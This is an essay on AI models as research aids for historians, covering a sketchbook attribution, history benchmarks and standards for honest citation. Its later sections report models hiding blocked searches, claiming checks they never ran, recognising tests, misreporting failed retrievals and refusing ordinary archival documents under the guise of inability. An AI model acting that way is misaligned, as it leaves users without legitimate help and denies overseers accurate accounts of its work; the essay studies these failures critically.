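Some historians now hand over most of their research to a model instead of only asking it for suggestions. They give it an open question, and the model looks for documents, forms a hypothesis and argues for it with little further instruction. In November 2026, one such attempt produced a name for the unknown artist of a sketchbook from 1808.

### An anonymous sketchbook

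The artist drew while travelling from Montreal to Fort William, a fur-trading post on Lake Superior, and back. The book was privately owned for decades until Yale's Beinecke Library bought it from a bookseller in 2020. Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, found it in the library's catalogue in 2022 and spent many hours trying to identify the artist.

In late October 2026, Humphries began testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. To find the model's limits, he asked it to identify the artist of a sketchbook, a task he thought impossible. With very little prompting, the model named the artist in 22 minutes (Humphries, 2026, *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*).

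The task was to identify who had made a book, which is a question of external criticism. The book has 84 pages, 34 of them with drawings or watercolours. Most of the pictures have short captions, but only three have dates. The first picture shows the coast of Newfoundland from a passing ship, so the artist had probably just arrived by sea. Later pictures show places around Montreal, and then Chaudière Falls, in what is now Ottawa, on 8 June.

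### From the itinerary to the journal

Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026), a news report based on Humphries's post, gives the fullest account of the model's next steps. The first clue came from the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur trader, who noted on 6 June 1808 that a man called Chabot had left for the interior with William McGillivray and William McKay. Chabot was Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, Viscount of Chabot, a French aristocrat who had served in the British army.

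Frobisher's entry proves only that Chabot could have made the sketches. He was on the right route at the right time, but so were his companions, and thousands of people travelled that route in the early nineteenth century. Suppose 200 people could have made the book, all equally likely, and that one in 20 of those who didn't make it would fit its dates and places by chance. About ten people besides the artist would then fit, so the odds against Chabot would still be about ten to one. (The real odds were surely better, because few fur traders had just crossed the Atlantic with a box of watercolours.)

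The model then found a footnote in the historian Juliette Reboul's 2014 doctoral thesis. The footnote mentions a journal of Chabot's travels, which survives on microfilm in a collection with copies at Cleveland State University. The footnote isn't evidence of who made the sketchbook, but it gave Humphries a source he could use to test the hypothesis. The model predicted that the journal would confirm the hypothesis.

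Humphries ordered copies and read the journal. On 18 June Chabot recorded his arrival at Fort St. Joseph, on Lake Huron, and wrote "I made a sketch". He described the same view of the fort that appears in the Yale book. The dates, places and handwriting in the two documents also matched.

The journal is much stronger evidence than Frobisher's diary. Suppose Chabot's journal had a 50% chance of mentioning that he drew this view if he was the artist, and a 1 in 1,000 chance if he wasn't. The entry then multiplies the odds that he was the artist by 500, from 10 to 1 against to 50 to 1 in favour, or a probability of 98%. If the journal had described the fort without mentioning a sketch, the odds against him would have doubled to about 20 to 1. The prediction was therefore a real test, because the journal could have counted against the model's answer.

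Chabot also had no reason to lie about the sketch. He was recording his day, not trying to prove that he owned a particular book, so his entry is the kind of unintended evidence that Bloch valued.

The handwriting matters because a companion sitting beside Chabot could have drawn the same view. The captions in the sketchbook are short but distinctive, with capitals that reach forward under the line and long-tailed *d*s that curl back around the word. The Polish report *Tajemnica sprzed 200 lat rozwiązana w 22 minuty. AI zidentyfikowała autora szkicownika*, from GeekWeek, notes that the two hands looked identical to Humphries, who says he is no expert on handwriting. A specialist's comparison would strengthen the case, but the attribution already looks very secure.

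### What the model left to other people

The subtitle of Humphries's post describes the model as able to research open problems "from end to end". The model chose its own sources, formed its own hypothesis and worked out how to test it, but it never read the journal, which settled the question. After 22 minutes, it had a good candidate, Chabot, and an untested prediction. Humphries then ordered the copies, compared the handwriting and decided that the evidence was sufficient.

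The model also depended on earlier work by Reboul, who had found the journal and cited it accurately in her thesis, and by whoever had microfilmed it. The thesis was about refugees from the French Revolution, so a historian of the Canadian fur trade would have had little reason to open it. A model that can search across specialisms has an advantage here.

Humphries gave the same problem to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which also named Chabot, after about 35 minutes, but did not find the journal. The name was correct and fitted the itinerary, but someone with only Fable's answer would have had no way to check it. The agreement between the models is weak corroboration, since they were probably working from many of the same public documents.

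The press reports add no independent support either. Punto Informatico's *GPT 6.2 Astra risolve un mistero storico in 20 minuti* gives Humphries's post as its source, and the others also rely on what he wrote or told interviewers. GeekWeek introduced a mistake by placing the footnote in Humphries's own doctoral thesis, so a reader trying to check it would look in the wrong book.

### Two historians who got there first

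Two people had already done what the model did, though Humphries had written in his first post that a human was unlikely to be able to replicate it. In a second post thirteen days later, *The Implications of Fast History*, Humphries (2026) reports that Abe Zettek, the curator at Fort William Historical Park, contacted him after reading the first. Zettek and a colleague, Shawn Patterson, had identified Chabot two years earlier while preparing a museum exhibit, and Zettek later found the journal as well. They had not published their findings or posted them online.

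Humphries had prompted their research without knowing it. In January 2023 he sent a copy of the Fort St. Joseph drawing to Parks Canada, the agency that runs the fort as a historic site. A historian at the fort passed it on that winter. Humphries heard nothing more and assumed the matter had gone no further.

Zettek and Patterson's work makes the attribution more secure, because they read the evidence without the model's answer in front of them. But it doesn't provide a second source for 1808, since Zettek's case and Humphries's both rely on Chabot's journal.

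Because Zettek and Patterson had kept the solution offline, the model almost certainly worked it out from the documents. If the solution had been online, the model might have found it or learned it in training and then presented it as a deduction.

Humphries draws a lesson about speed from the two investigations. The difference is striking, but the comparison is a little unfair because the curators also had to run a museum, and the model's 22 minutes exclude the time it took to obtain and read the journal. According to Punto Informatico, Humphries needed about three full days to write up the discovery.

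### How much one problem can show

Some readers objected that identifying an artist isn't typical of what historians do. Humphries replies that a professional public historian had been working on the same problem as part of his job, so it must be typical of at least one kind of historical work. His reply is fair, because archivists and curators routinely attribute documents, and other historians rely on those attributions being correct.

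But an attribution has one correct answer, and here a single document could confirm it. Historians can't determine from any journal why the fur trade declined or what it meant to the people who worked in it. Humphries compares his field with mathematics, where models went from easy problems to famous ones within a year. A computer can check a finished proof, though, and historians often have no comparable way to check an interpretation. Punto Informatico reports that Humphries doesn't think models are ready for high-level interpretation.

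We also don't know how many problems the model failed to solve. Before the sketchbook, Humphries had given it other open questions about fur trade sources. It often answered with cautious hypotheses, which may have been right if the evidence was thin, but the questions remained open. The number of failures matters because a model that solves only one in ten such problems would still have a 65% chance of solving at least one if given ten. Humphries did choose the sketchbook before he knew how the test would turn out, which is better than choosing it afterwards. But if the model had failed, he would be unlikely to have written a post with the same title, and few newspapers would have covered it.

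Humphries has been more restrained than some of his admirers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, praised the model for solving a major historical mystery. Humphries told Business Insider that a human could have done the same research, but that the documents mention hundreds of people and checking each of them would take years. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) relays the interview in *历史学家用AI查明200年匿名素描本作者，称AI仍有局限、自己对它很矛盾* (2026). In it, Humphries also says that his feelings about the technology are far more mixed than people suppose and that he doesn't use it to write. A librarian at Yale welcomed the discovery, but the university had not yet acted on it.

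### Checking a merchant's sums

Humphries gave the same model a longer and duller task, which may be closer to what most historians want from it. He asked it to correct an 8,002-row transcription of a merchant's daybook against 353 images of the pages. The model used the merchant's arithmetic to look for errors. If a row records eight gallons at four shillings each but a total of twelve shillings, somebody has probably misread a 3 as an 8. The model worked through thousands of quantities, prices and totals in a few hours. Two earlier models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5, had done the job less thoroughly.

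Arithmetic is a good check because it comes from the document itself, but it can't reveal a misread name or misidentified goods. It also fails where the merchant got his sums wrong, since a model that changes a figure to correct the total would erase a genuine eighteenth-century mistake, much as the models in Levchenko's test erased old Russian spellings. Humphries found the model's work consistently sound, though some of its explanations were worded so oddly that they seemed wrong at first. His assessment is valuable because he knows the material, but it is one expert's impression, without an error rate.

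### Four hundred questions about one examination

Tests with many tasks show failures as well as successes. In *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the test ProHist-Bench around the Chinese imperial examination, which selected officials for more than 1,300 years. They chose one subject because historians also specialize. Historians wrote 400 questions from 125 reference works, and a second historian reviewed each one.

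The questions come in four kinds:

- 90 ask for the meaning of a term, such as the title of a successful candidate.
- 150 ask for facts, such as how inspectors at the entrance stopped candidates from cheating.
- 120 ask for a discussion with comparisons and evidence.
- 40 ask for an essay that a candidate of the time might have written, in the correct form and without any characters that were taboo.

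Historians also wrote 10,891 scoring criteria, about 27 per question. Criteria that test reasoning are worth more points than those that test recall, and serious errors lose points. An answer's score is the points it earns, minus penalties, as a percentage of the points available. If a question offers 40 points and an answer earns 12 but loses 2, it scores 25%.

Gao and colleagues tested 18 models. The overall scores below exclude the imitation essays. The other columns give the share of criteria that the model met for three skills:

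| Model | Overall score | Evidentiary reasoning | Organising facts | Integrating viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 28.14 | 38% | 25% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.87 | 28% | 24% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (thinking) | 26.73 | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| GLM-4.6 | 24.32 | 31% | 23% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 14.08 | 21% | 13% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.99 | 15% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.72 | 2% | 3% | 2% |

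The 18 models met between 0% and 38% of the criteria for evidentiary reasoning. Qwen3-235B scored highest, and a small OpenAI model that failed the whole test scored lowest. Gao and colleagues found that the models often reached conclusions without a complete chain of evidence or a correct timeline. The models did even worse at integrating viewpoints, which includes dealing with conflicting records, and none met more than 23% of those criteria.

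These results are poor, but weak reasoning wasn't the main reason. In 15 of the 18 models, the share for evidentiary reasoning was higher than for organising facts, and facts make up 59% of the criteria. The two highest-scoring models also made few serious errors, incurring no type of penalty more than 5% of the time. So a score of 28 seems to mean mostly that the answer left out things the historians wanted, not that most of it was false.

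About 20 history professors and doctoral students also took the test, some with reference works and some without. On questions that called for discussion, the best models scored almost as well as the historians, whose own scores were low, so a low score there doesn't by itself show that a model falls short of professional standards. On questions about terms and facts, the best models scored far below the historians who had reference works, partly because those historians could look things up.

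Gao and colleagues tried giving the models retrieved documents. On average, this worked less well than a prompt asking for professional work, probably because the document collection contained little good material on the subject and irrelevant fragments interfered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 26.01 with the professional prompt and 15.89 with retrieval. A better collection could plausibly change that result.

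Qwen3-Max scored 87.08 on the imitation essays, compared with 17.71 on the other questions, and most models met nearly all the criteria for classical style. Marking only the essays would have made Qwen3-Max look like an excellent historian. Trzoss and colleagues found the same problem with the Polish *Matura*, where essays that argued the wrong side of a question earned nearly full marks.

There are reasons for caution about the exact scores. DeepSeek-R1 marked all the answers, including its own, and came second. Its marks had a correlation of 0.77 with historians' marks on a sample of 50 answers, which is good but leaves room for a bias towards its own style. Chinese models did well, as expected on a Chinese subject, and the ranking would probably be different for another subject, such as the Hanseatic League. The historians' checks also missed an error in one of the paper's sample questions,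 which gives the 46th year of the Qianlong emperor's reign as 1749 instead of 1781.

### Questions designed to be hard to look up

ProHist-Bench mostly tests what a model can write without doing research. *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents HistBench, which is closer to the work on the sketchbook. Its 414 questions, in 29 languages, are based on manuscripts, inscriptions, images, recordings and printed texts. More than 40 contributors, including doctoral students and other specialists, wrote the questions and tried to make them hard to answer with a simple search.

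Qiu and colleagues also built HistAgent, which gives a language model tools for reading handwriting, translating, tracing images and searching scholarly literature. A system gets a question right if its final answer is correct. For two of the systems, the researchers also counted how many questions they got right in at least one of two attempts:

| System | Right at the first attempt | Right in at least one of two |
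|---|---|---|
| HistAgent, using GPT-4o | 27.54% | 36.47% |
| Open Deep Research, using GPT-4o | 20.29% | 25.12% |
| GPT-4o with web search | 18.60% | – |
| Grok 3 with web search | 17.63% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 with web search | 14.49% | – |

HistAgent answered 114 questions correctly at the first attempt, 37 more than GPT-4o with ordinary web search. Both used the same language model, so the improvement came from HistAgent's tools and workflow. The second column is less useful to a historian, because if two attempts give different answers and one is right, somebody still has to find out which.

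The scores are low partly because Qiu and colleagues wanted questions that would challenge the models of the time. They tried the questions on language models before experts gave them a final review. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and is now very old, so we can infer little from these scores about how GPT-6.2 Astra would do.

Marking only the final answer also ignores whether a model found evidence for it. HistBench would have given Astra and Fable the same mark for naming Chabot, although only Astra found the journal. ProHist-Bench awards points for evidence, but its main test gives models no archive to search. Neither test measures the most impressive part of Astra's work, which was finding a document that could have proved its answer wrong.

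### What the optimists and sceptics disagree about

In January 2025, Benjamin Breen judged that the leading models had become very good historians. In March 2026, Hutchinson argued that models' scores collapse when questions are open-ended and when the test material can't have been in their training data. Both could be right, because they were discussing different models doing different tasks.

| Evidence | Date | Models | Task | Result |
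|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breen's tests | January 2025 | The leading models of the day | Work on documents he supplied | "Very good historians" |
| Qiu and colleagues | June 2025 | GPT-4o, Grok 3, DeepSeek-R1 | Find a short answer, with tools or web search | 14–28% right at the first attempt |
| Gao and colleagues | April 2026 | Up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | Write full answers, mostly from memory | At best 28 out of 100 |
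| The *Matura* study | 2026 | Up to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Answer exam questions about printed extracts | Up to 96.6% |
| Humphries | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Research one open problem | Correct, and later confirmed |

The tasks explain the differences in scores better than the dates of the studies do. The *Matura* study and ProHist-Bench came out in the same year and tested models only months apart in age, yet the best scores were 96.6% and 28.14, respectively. A pupil's exam provides the extract and asks a narrow question about it, and Breen also provided the documents. A question on ProHist-Bench may have 30 criteria that the model can't see, and the model has to recall the material unaided.

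These results fit the first half of Hutchinson's argument but don't prove it. The two tests also differ in subject, language, difficulty and marking, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from asking open questions. An experimenter could find out by asking about the same facts both with and without a choice of answers, and having historians mark both sets.

The second half is harder to judge. The models may have seen the *Matura* papers in training. The sketchbook was a very clean test, because the question was open and the answer unpublished, and Astra solved it. One success can't refute a claim about average scores, but it shows that the collapse isn't inevitable. Hutchinson also wrote eight months before Humphries's post, before Astra existed.

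The team behind the Seshat databank, which supplied the questions for HiST-LLM, has described its experience of generating historical data with models, where the aim is to produce many small facts rather than one discovery. HiST-LLM drew on about 36,000 entries. If a model filled in that many and got 95% of them right, 1,800 would be wrong. Humphries could order one journal to check one name, but nobody can do that for 36,000 entries, so the databank's users would need to know which kinds of entry the model tends to get wrong.

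So Breen, Hutchinson and the Seshat team disagree less than they seem to. They still disagree about how far success with documents a historian has chosen carries over to documents the model must find itself, and how far success with a single attribution carries over to a whole field.

Zettek and Patterson's exhibit suggests a way to test this, because their unpublished answer happened to serve as a hidden answer key. Other museums and archives must have attributions in their files that they have never put online. If 50 curators each contributed one, researchers could give the objects to several models and count the correct names, the wrong names and the cases where a model found the document that settles the attribution. The test should also include some objects that the curators have failed to identify. Humphries wanted an impossible task to find the model's limits, and these objects would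 show whether a model reports that it failed or gives a name anyway.

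## What honest reporting of evidence requires

A model that can't identify the artist of a sketchbook is still useful if it reports its failure and lists where it looked. Historians expect the same of one another, and most of their expectations follow from what a writer promises in a footnote.

### What a writer promises in a footnote

Suppose a historian writes that King Alfonso employed Valla and cites page 4 of Coleman's introduction. She is promising her readers that she consulted Coleman, that she used the edition she names, and that page 4 supports her sentence. If any of these three things is untrue, she has misled them, even though Alfonso did employ Valla.

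Readers also assume from her footnotes as a whole that she looked in the obvious places and left out nothing that would change the result. She could keep the promise in every footnote and still mislead them by citing three letters that support her and ignoring a fourth in the same box that doesn't.

A writer should claim to have read only what she has read, and say whether she read it in the original, in translation or through another author. She should distinguish between quotation, paraphrase and inference. She should also tell readers when sources conflict, a search finds nothing or a document won't open, and state her conclusions with as much confidence as the evidence supports.

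The duties apply to a model's answer as soon as it contains references, because readers understand those references in the same way. A model counts as having read a source if its text was in the model's input when the model wrote the sentence that cites the source. If the input held only the two lines that a search engine displays, the model has read only those two lines. These duties are standards for a piece of writing, and the people who build a model or publish its answers are responsible for meeting them.

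### Repairing a misleading answer

Here is an invented answer to whether the council of a small Baltic port banned rye exports in 1697. The people, books and documents in it are also invented.

> In March 1697 the council banned all exports of rye because the harvest had failed. Its minutes order that "no rye shall leave this harbour" (Council Minutes, 1697). The merchant Johann Reimers confirms the ban in his letters. The council enforced it strictly.

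Suppose a log shows what evidence the model had. It opened one page, an English review of a German book by Elisabeth Harms. According to the reviewer, Harms found an order against exporting rye in the minutes for March 1697, and the port's toll register lists rye leaving in May. Search results also showed two undated lines from a letter in which Reimers complains that he is not allowed to ship his rye. A scan of Harms's book would not load, and a search of the town archive's online catalogue for the minutes found nothing.

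Much of the answer may be true, but it meets none of these duties. Citing the minutes implies that the model read them. An honest answer would name the source it did read: "A review of Elisabeth Harms's book reports that the council forbade the export of rye in March 1697." It would describe the evidence about Reimers just as precisely: "A search result shows two undated lines of a letter in which the merchant Johann Reimers complains that he may not ship his rye." The lines could come from another year, so they confirm much less than the original answer claims.

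Readers also need to know how many people stand between them and the document. A model could write, "Harms read the minutes in German, but this answer relies on an English reviewer's description of her book." Models often reach scholarship indirectly. In *Generative AI and History in 2025*, a historian describes a 7,000-word survey of writing about the American state in the West, produced by ChatGPT's research agent. It contained no invented references, but for an article by William Novak it cited a blog post that excerpted another site's post, which summarised a journal's roundtable on the article. The summary was accurate, and the model probably used the blog because it couldn't get past the journal's paywall. Readers should still be told about the intermediate sources, since anyone along the way could have changed Novak's argument.

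Web pages can change, so a model that cites one should record when it opened the page. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page on which OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra. A copy from about ten minutes before the company announced the page gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. A copy from two hours later gave 2%, and OpenAI afterwards restored the 4.2% figure. Two careful people could have cited the same address on the same day for figures that differed by a factor of two.

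The worst fault in the rye answer is that the model put the reviewer's paraphrase of the order in quotation marks, as if it were the council's own words. The model also presented the failed harvest as fact, though it is a guess. A better answer would be, "The reviewer neither quotes the order nor explains it. A bad harvest is a plausible reason, but only a guess."

The answer ignores the toll register, which is hard to reconcile with strict enforcement: "The reviewer also mentions rye leaving the port that May, so the council may have lifted the ban or allowed exceptions."

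The model should also report what it tried and failed to find: "A scan of Harms's book would not load, and a search of the town archive's online catalogue found no minutes." Finally, it should make clear how confident it is. The repaired answer can begin with its conclusion: "The council probably banned rye exports in March 1697, but it isn't clear for how long."

Together the repairs are about three times as long as the original. People who want a quick answer can stop after the first sentence, and historians get a list of what to look for next.

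### "I could not open it" and "it is closed"

A report of a failure also has to describe the failure correctly. *An Epistemic Failure* (Tow, 2026) gives an example. Tow asked ChatGPT to read 187 documents from his website, an archive of essays and inventions, and suggest questions that might interest visitors. ChatGPT reported that it couldn't reach some of the pages, speculated about blocked crawlers and server restrictions, and based its advice partly on which documents it thought it couldn't examine.

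The pages were available, and all 187 arrived when Tow had Claude request them from his server. After he had objected several times, ChatGPT found one of the missing documents by another route. He never identified the fault, but he could see the mistake in reasoning, which was to treat a failed retrieval as a fact about the website. A historian who reads that an archive has closed a file may drop the subject, whereas she would try again if she read only that the file would not open.

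Waddington describes two cases in which a system said it couldn't read a document but may have been refusing to. She gave one system a link to the Hossbach Memorandum, a Nuremberg exhibit that history students have read for decades, and it replied that it lacked the capacity to help. On another occasion she uploaded a record of Hitler's conference with his commanders in November 1939. The system identified the title and date, then claimed that it couldn't process the document. Waddington calls this "will not" disguised as "cannot". A technical fault could also interrupt a reading halfway, so her explanation isn't proved. The distinction is still useful because a refusal will probably recur with other documents on the same subject, while a fault may soon disappear.

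### Tests of whether models report obstacles

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, use the term "agentic upward deception" for a model that meets an obstacle, conceals its failure and takes unrequested actions without reporting them, much as employees sometimes hide a failure from their manager.

One test of honest reporting in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) resembles a historian's failed search. The model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool isn't available, and the testers count how often its final message fails to mention this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra when both were set to reason as long as they could. In a second test, on programming tasks, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, for example by claiming to have checked something when it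 hadn't.

OpenAI picked the programming tasks because they were likely to provoke dishonesty, and ran both tests without the standing instructions that discourage dishonesty in its products. A simulation based on 54,218 tasks from inside the company is a better guide to ordinary work. In that simulation, a monitoring program flagged minor misbehaviour, which includes overstating confidence or success, in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol.

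In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce the omissions.

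OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", but a model can mislead readers without intending to. Suppose a historian asks a model to compare a merchant's three wills, and only two of the scans open. If the model writes about "the wills" without saying that the third didn't open, she will draw conclusions about a document that neither she nor the model has read. The tests covered software and office work, so they can't show how often this happens with archives. Added instructions helped in those tests, which suggests that asking the model to list everything that failed to open would be a simple precaution.

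Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, considers even the unchanged scores bad news, because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. OpenAI's simulation provides some support for this view, since Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. But when OpenAI excluded cases where either model showed such awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol.

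### What developers and historians ask

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution describing how it wants its model Claude to behave (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). According to a third-party summary, *Claude's Constitution*, the document's standard of honesty requires Claude to be truthful and calibrated, to avoid "epistemic cowardice", and not to deceive or manipulate. The constitution also holds Claude to the standard of a conscientious professional, which includes being honest about what it did and didn't do.

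OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The 2025 versions tell models not to mislead users, either by making false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would change the users' understanding. They also rank a confident wrong answer as worse than no answer.

The American Historical Association's *Statement on Standards of Professional Conduct* sets similar standards for historians, who should not misrepresent their sources or omit evidence against their own interpretation, and should leave a clear trail for others to follow. The British universities' benchmark statement, which Waddington uses in her teaching, says history graduates should understand that the record is conflicting, ambiguous and incomplete.

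These documents agree about overconfidence and about leaving out inconvenient facts, but they differ over intention. Rules against lying and deceiving mostly concern what a speaker believes and tries to do, so a model might not break them if it writes a reference from its weights and nothing in its workings indicates that the reference is a guess. A footnote, however, has to be accurate whatever the writer believed. A historian who sincerely thinks she read the minutes, when she read a review of a book about them, has still misdescribed her evidence.

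Calibration closes part of this gap, because a model that is unsure whether a reference exists should say so. The developers' documents only implicitly cover whether a model saw the original or a translation, which is understandable because they also have to cover recipes and computer code.

Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules, because people or models can apply rules badly in situations nobody foresaw. But it grants that rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable". A rule would suit the duty not to cite a source as read without having read it, because a program can compare an answer's references with a log of the pages the system opened. Telling a fair paraphrase from a slanted one takes judgement.

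The constitution also treats excessive caution as a real risk. A developer who went too far in avoiding it might train a model to leave failed searches out of its answers as clutter. Historians would find those answers less helpful because they would have to repeat the searches.

In its 2025 guidance for teachers and students on AI in history education, the American Historical Association warns that generative AI produces text and images, "not truths", and calls for clear rules about when students may use the tools. So the association places the responsibility on the user in both of its documents, while the developers use theirs to try to build some of it into the model.

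### The argument against trusting models

Trusting a report of evidence means accepting what it claims about the sources without checking. The case against doing this with models runs as follows:

1. A report of evidence deserves trust only if it depends on its source, so that a different source would have led to a different report.
2. A model's reference may not depend on the source it names.
3. Readers can't tell from the text whether it does.
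4. So readers have to check the reference before they use it.

The first premise explains why a lucky guess isn't good enough. It also suggests an experiment that anyone can do. Change "Alfonso" to "Ferdinand" in a copy of Coleman's introduction, give the copy to a model and ask who employed Valla. If the model answers "Alfonso" and cites page 4 without comment, the page played no part in the answer. (A model that answers "Alfonso" and points out that the copy has a different name has done better than one that simply repeats "Ferdinand".)

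Plenty of evidence supports the second premise. Tow summarises an investigation of roughly 1,200 ChatGPT answers, which researchers at RESONEO reported in Search Engine Land in August 2026. ChatGPT opened only 759 of the 61,332 pages that searches returned, or 1.2%. In the free mode that most people use, it opened no pages for 93% of answers. It also cited results without preview text more often than results with it (14.9% against 8.2%).

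Those figures come secondhand from Tow, and one of them conflicts with his statement that all 759 openings happened in paid sessions. If that were true, the figure for free answers should be 100%, not 93%. Anyone who needs the exact numbers will need to check the original, but the general finding that ChatGPT seldom opened the pages its searches found doesn't depend on them.

The word "may" makes the second premise too weak to single out models. Human references may not depend on their sources either, because authors copy references from one another without looking them up. Nobody can see that in the finished text, so by the same argument we should check every historian too. Readers don't, because they know how historians train and what a historian loses if she is caught inventing something, and they can ask her for her notes. Singling out models requires evidence either that their references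 fail more often or that readers have no comparable grounds for trusting them.

The third premise is true of the text alone, but a system can also supply a record of its searches. According to one tester's notes, *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw*, OpenAI's API returns the search queries and the URLs of all pages consulted, including those the answer doesn't cite. A reader can use this list to catch a citation to a page the system never consulted.

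Besides listing addresses, a useful record would show which pages the system opened, whether each attempt succeeded, when the site sent the text and which passages reached the model. Tow describes a website operator who asked OpenAI for something like this in October 2026. OpenAI's tool could read one of his pages but failed when he added a tracking label to the address, even though his server sent the same 16,662 characters both times. He couldn't tell whether the request had failed on the way or had never left OpenAI, and his question was still unanswered later that month.

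Software has to record what the model read, because asking the model only produces more text. ChatGPT once refused to draw a German soldier from 1940 for Waddington but agreed to draw one from 1941. It explained that people associate 1940 more closely with Nazi ideology, which is a strange reason given that Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

Even a complete record proves only that the passage was available to the system. Research agents open many pages and still attach claims to pages that don't support them. With a good record, readers no longer need to check whether the system read the source, but they still need to check that the source supports the claim. If the record links to the exact passage, this may take a minute instead of half an hour.

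### The argument for trusting them

Medical authors misquote their sources about one time in six, yet readers trust them without looking up every reference. If a model makes no more mistakes than people at the same task, it seems inconsistent to trust the people and not the model.

*Generative AI and History in 2025* describes a historian's assessment of an AI-generated survey of the American West. The historian thought it was in some respects better than any such essay they had written as a doctoral student, though it was too long and cited scholarship too indirectly. This is one person's view of one report, but the historian knew the field well and found no glaring mistakes.

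The argument works only if human and machine error rates are comparable, but the rates now available come from very different material. The rates must also be stable, and Fortune found that one rate on OpenAI's launch page had changed.

Equal error rates can have different effects. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question, each consults a different historian, and each historian independently has a 5% chance of being wrong. About 50 people get a wrong answer, and the mistake will probably come out when they compare notes with the others. Now suppose they all ask one model, which is wrong on 5% of questions and gives everyone the same answer. The average is still 50 wrong answers per question, but they all fall on one question in 20, where all 1,000 people are wrong. Comparing notes won't reveal that mistake, because everyone has the same answer.

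Real models fall in between, because their answers vary from one attempt to the next. Different models can also share a fault. In June 2025, Waddington asked four leading models about effective forest management. All four left out Indigenous practice, which mainstream environmental research documents extensively, and a newer model did the same in March 2026. A popular textbook can similarly mislead a generation of students, but a developer can at least correct a model for everyone at once, which a publisher can't do with textbooks already in print.

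Waddington also objects that the failures are "visible only to the people who least need the tool". If she is right, a low error rate doesn't help beginners much, since they can't tell which answers are wrong.

Waddington's own examples support this only in part. A student could have found out who wrote *Der Giftpilz* from a library catalogue, and a text search would have identified the passage from *Mein Kampf*. These checks take effort but little expertise. The answers about forests, however, contained no mistake to look up, so somebody had to know what was missing. When Waddington asked why it was missing, the models responded with an apology and the missing material. They gave an explanation only when she asked again.

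Interpretation is just as hard for a beginner to check. One system described an antisemitic German election poster to Waddington and called a group of figures idealised "Aryans". The figures were caricatures of Jewish politicians, so the description reversed the poster's meaning. A blind researcher who depended on that description could not have discovered the error.

So Waddington's objection is strong for omissions and interpretations and weaker for facts that people can look up. People can also learn to notice more. In her nine-week course at Leeds, history students compare models' answers with the scholarship and see how the answers change with the wording of the question. But most people who ask a chatbot about the past aren't history students.

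Beginners can't spot the mistakes in a chatbot's answer or in a scholarly book. With a book, they depend on reviewers and rival historians, who can spot the mistakes and publish corrections where beginners may find them, but nobody reviews an answer that a chatbot gives to one person.

The remaining objection is that no one answers for a model's mistakes. A model has no career to lose, though the people who use models sometimes face consequences, as the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* and the professor in Hong Kong did. When someone signs the work, readers can trust that person to have checked it, and the choice of software matters less. No one has signed an answer that a reader takes directly from a chatbot. A developer could partly fill the signer's role by publishing corrections, as a newspaper does.

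### Relying on work that you can check

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance in a 1986 essay, *Trust and Antitrust*. We can rely on something without supposing it has any commitment to us. Kant's neighbours, for example, could set their clocks by his regular habits. If he had slept late one morning, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because he had never agreed to keep time for them.

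A historian can rely on a model in this way for any task where a check would catch the mistakes that matter. Humphries did this with the sketchbook, accepting the name Chabot only after he had read the journal. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long the checking takes compared with the work it saves.

Suppose a historian intends to read every source she cites, as she should. Finding a source herself takes her s minutes. If she uses a model instead, a share f of its suggestions turn out to be useless. Each of these wastes w minutes before she gives up on it and finds a replacement herself. She has to read the good sources in either case, so the reading time cancels out, and the model saves her time if:

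f × (w + s) < s, or f < s/(s + w)

If a researcher takes 20 minutes to find a journal article and 10 to dismiss a useless suggestion, the model saves her time as long as fewer than two-thirds of its suggestions are useless. Many models that do badly in the audits would meet that threshold. If the source is a letter, and dismissing it takes a six-hour trip to an archive, the threshold falls to about 5%, which hardly any model in the audits of references from memory would meet.

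She could write to the archivist before travelling, but then the archivist would do the work. The ICRC advises readers that they may have to investigate a reference's administrative history to find out whether the reference is genuine.

The calculation also leaves out any important source that the model failed to mention.

Often nobody will read every source. An editor might check 30 of a manuscript's 200 references at random. If all 30 are good, that is encouraging, but some of the others could still be bad. If 10 of the 200 were bad, a sample of 30 would miss all of them about one time in five. Accepting a model's answer unchecked is sensible when little depends on it, as with a question that came up over dinner.

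Some of a model's outputs are harder to check than others. Someone who reads old handwriting can compare a transcribed page with its image in a few minutes. But if a model summarises 300 letters, a historian has to read all 300 to be sure that it hasn't left out the most important one. At five minutes each, that takes 25 hours, and the summary has saved her no time. She can instead use the summary to decide which letters to read first, and then a bad summary only means that she reads them in a poor order.
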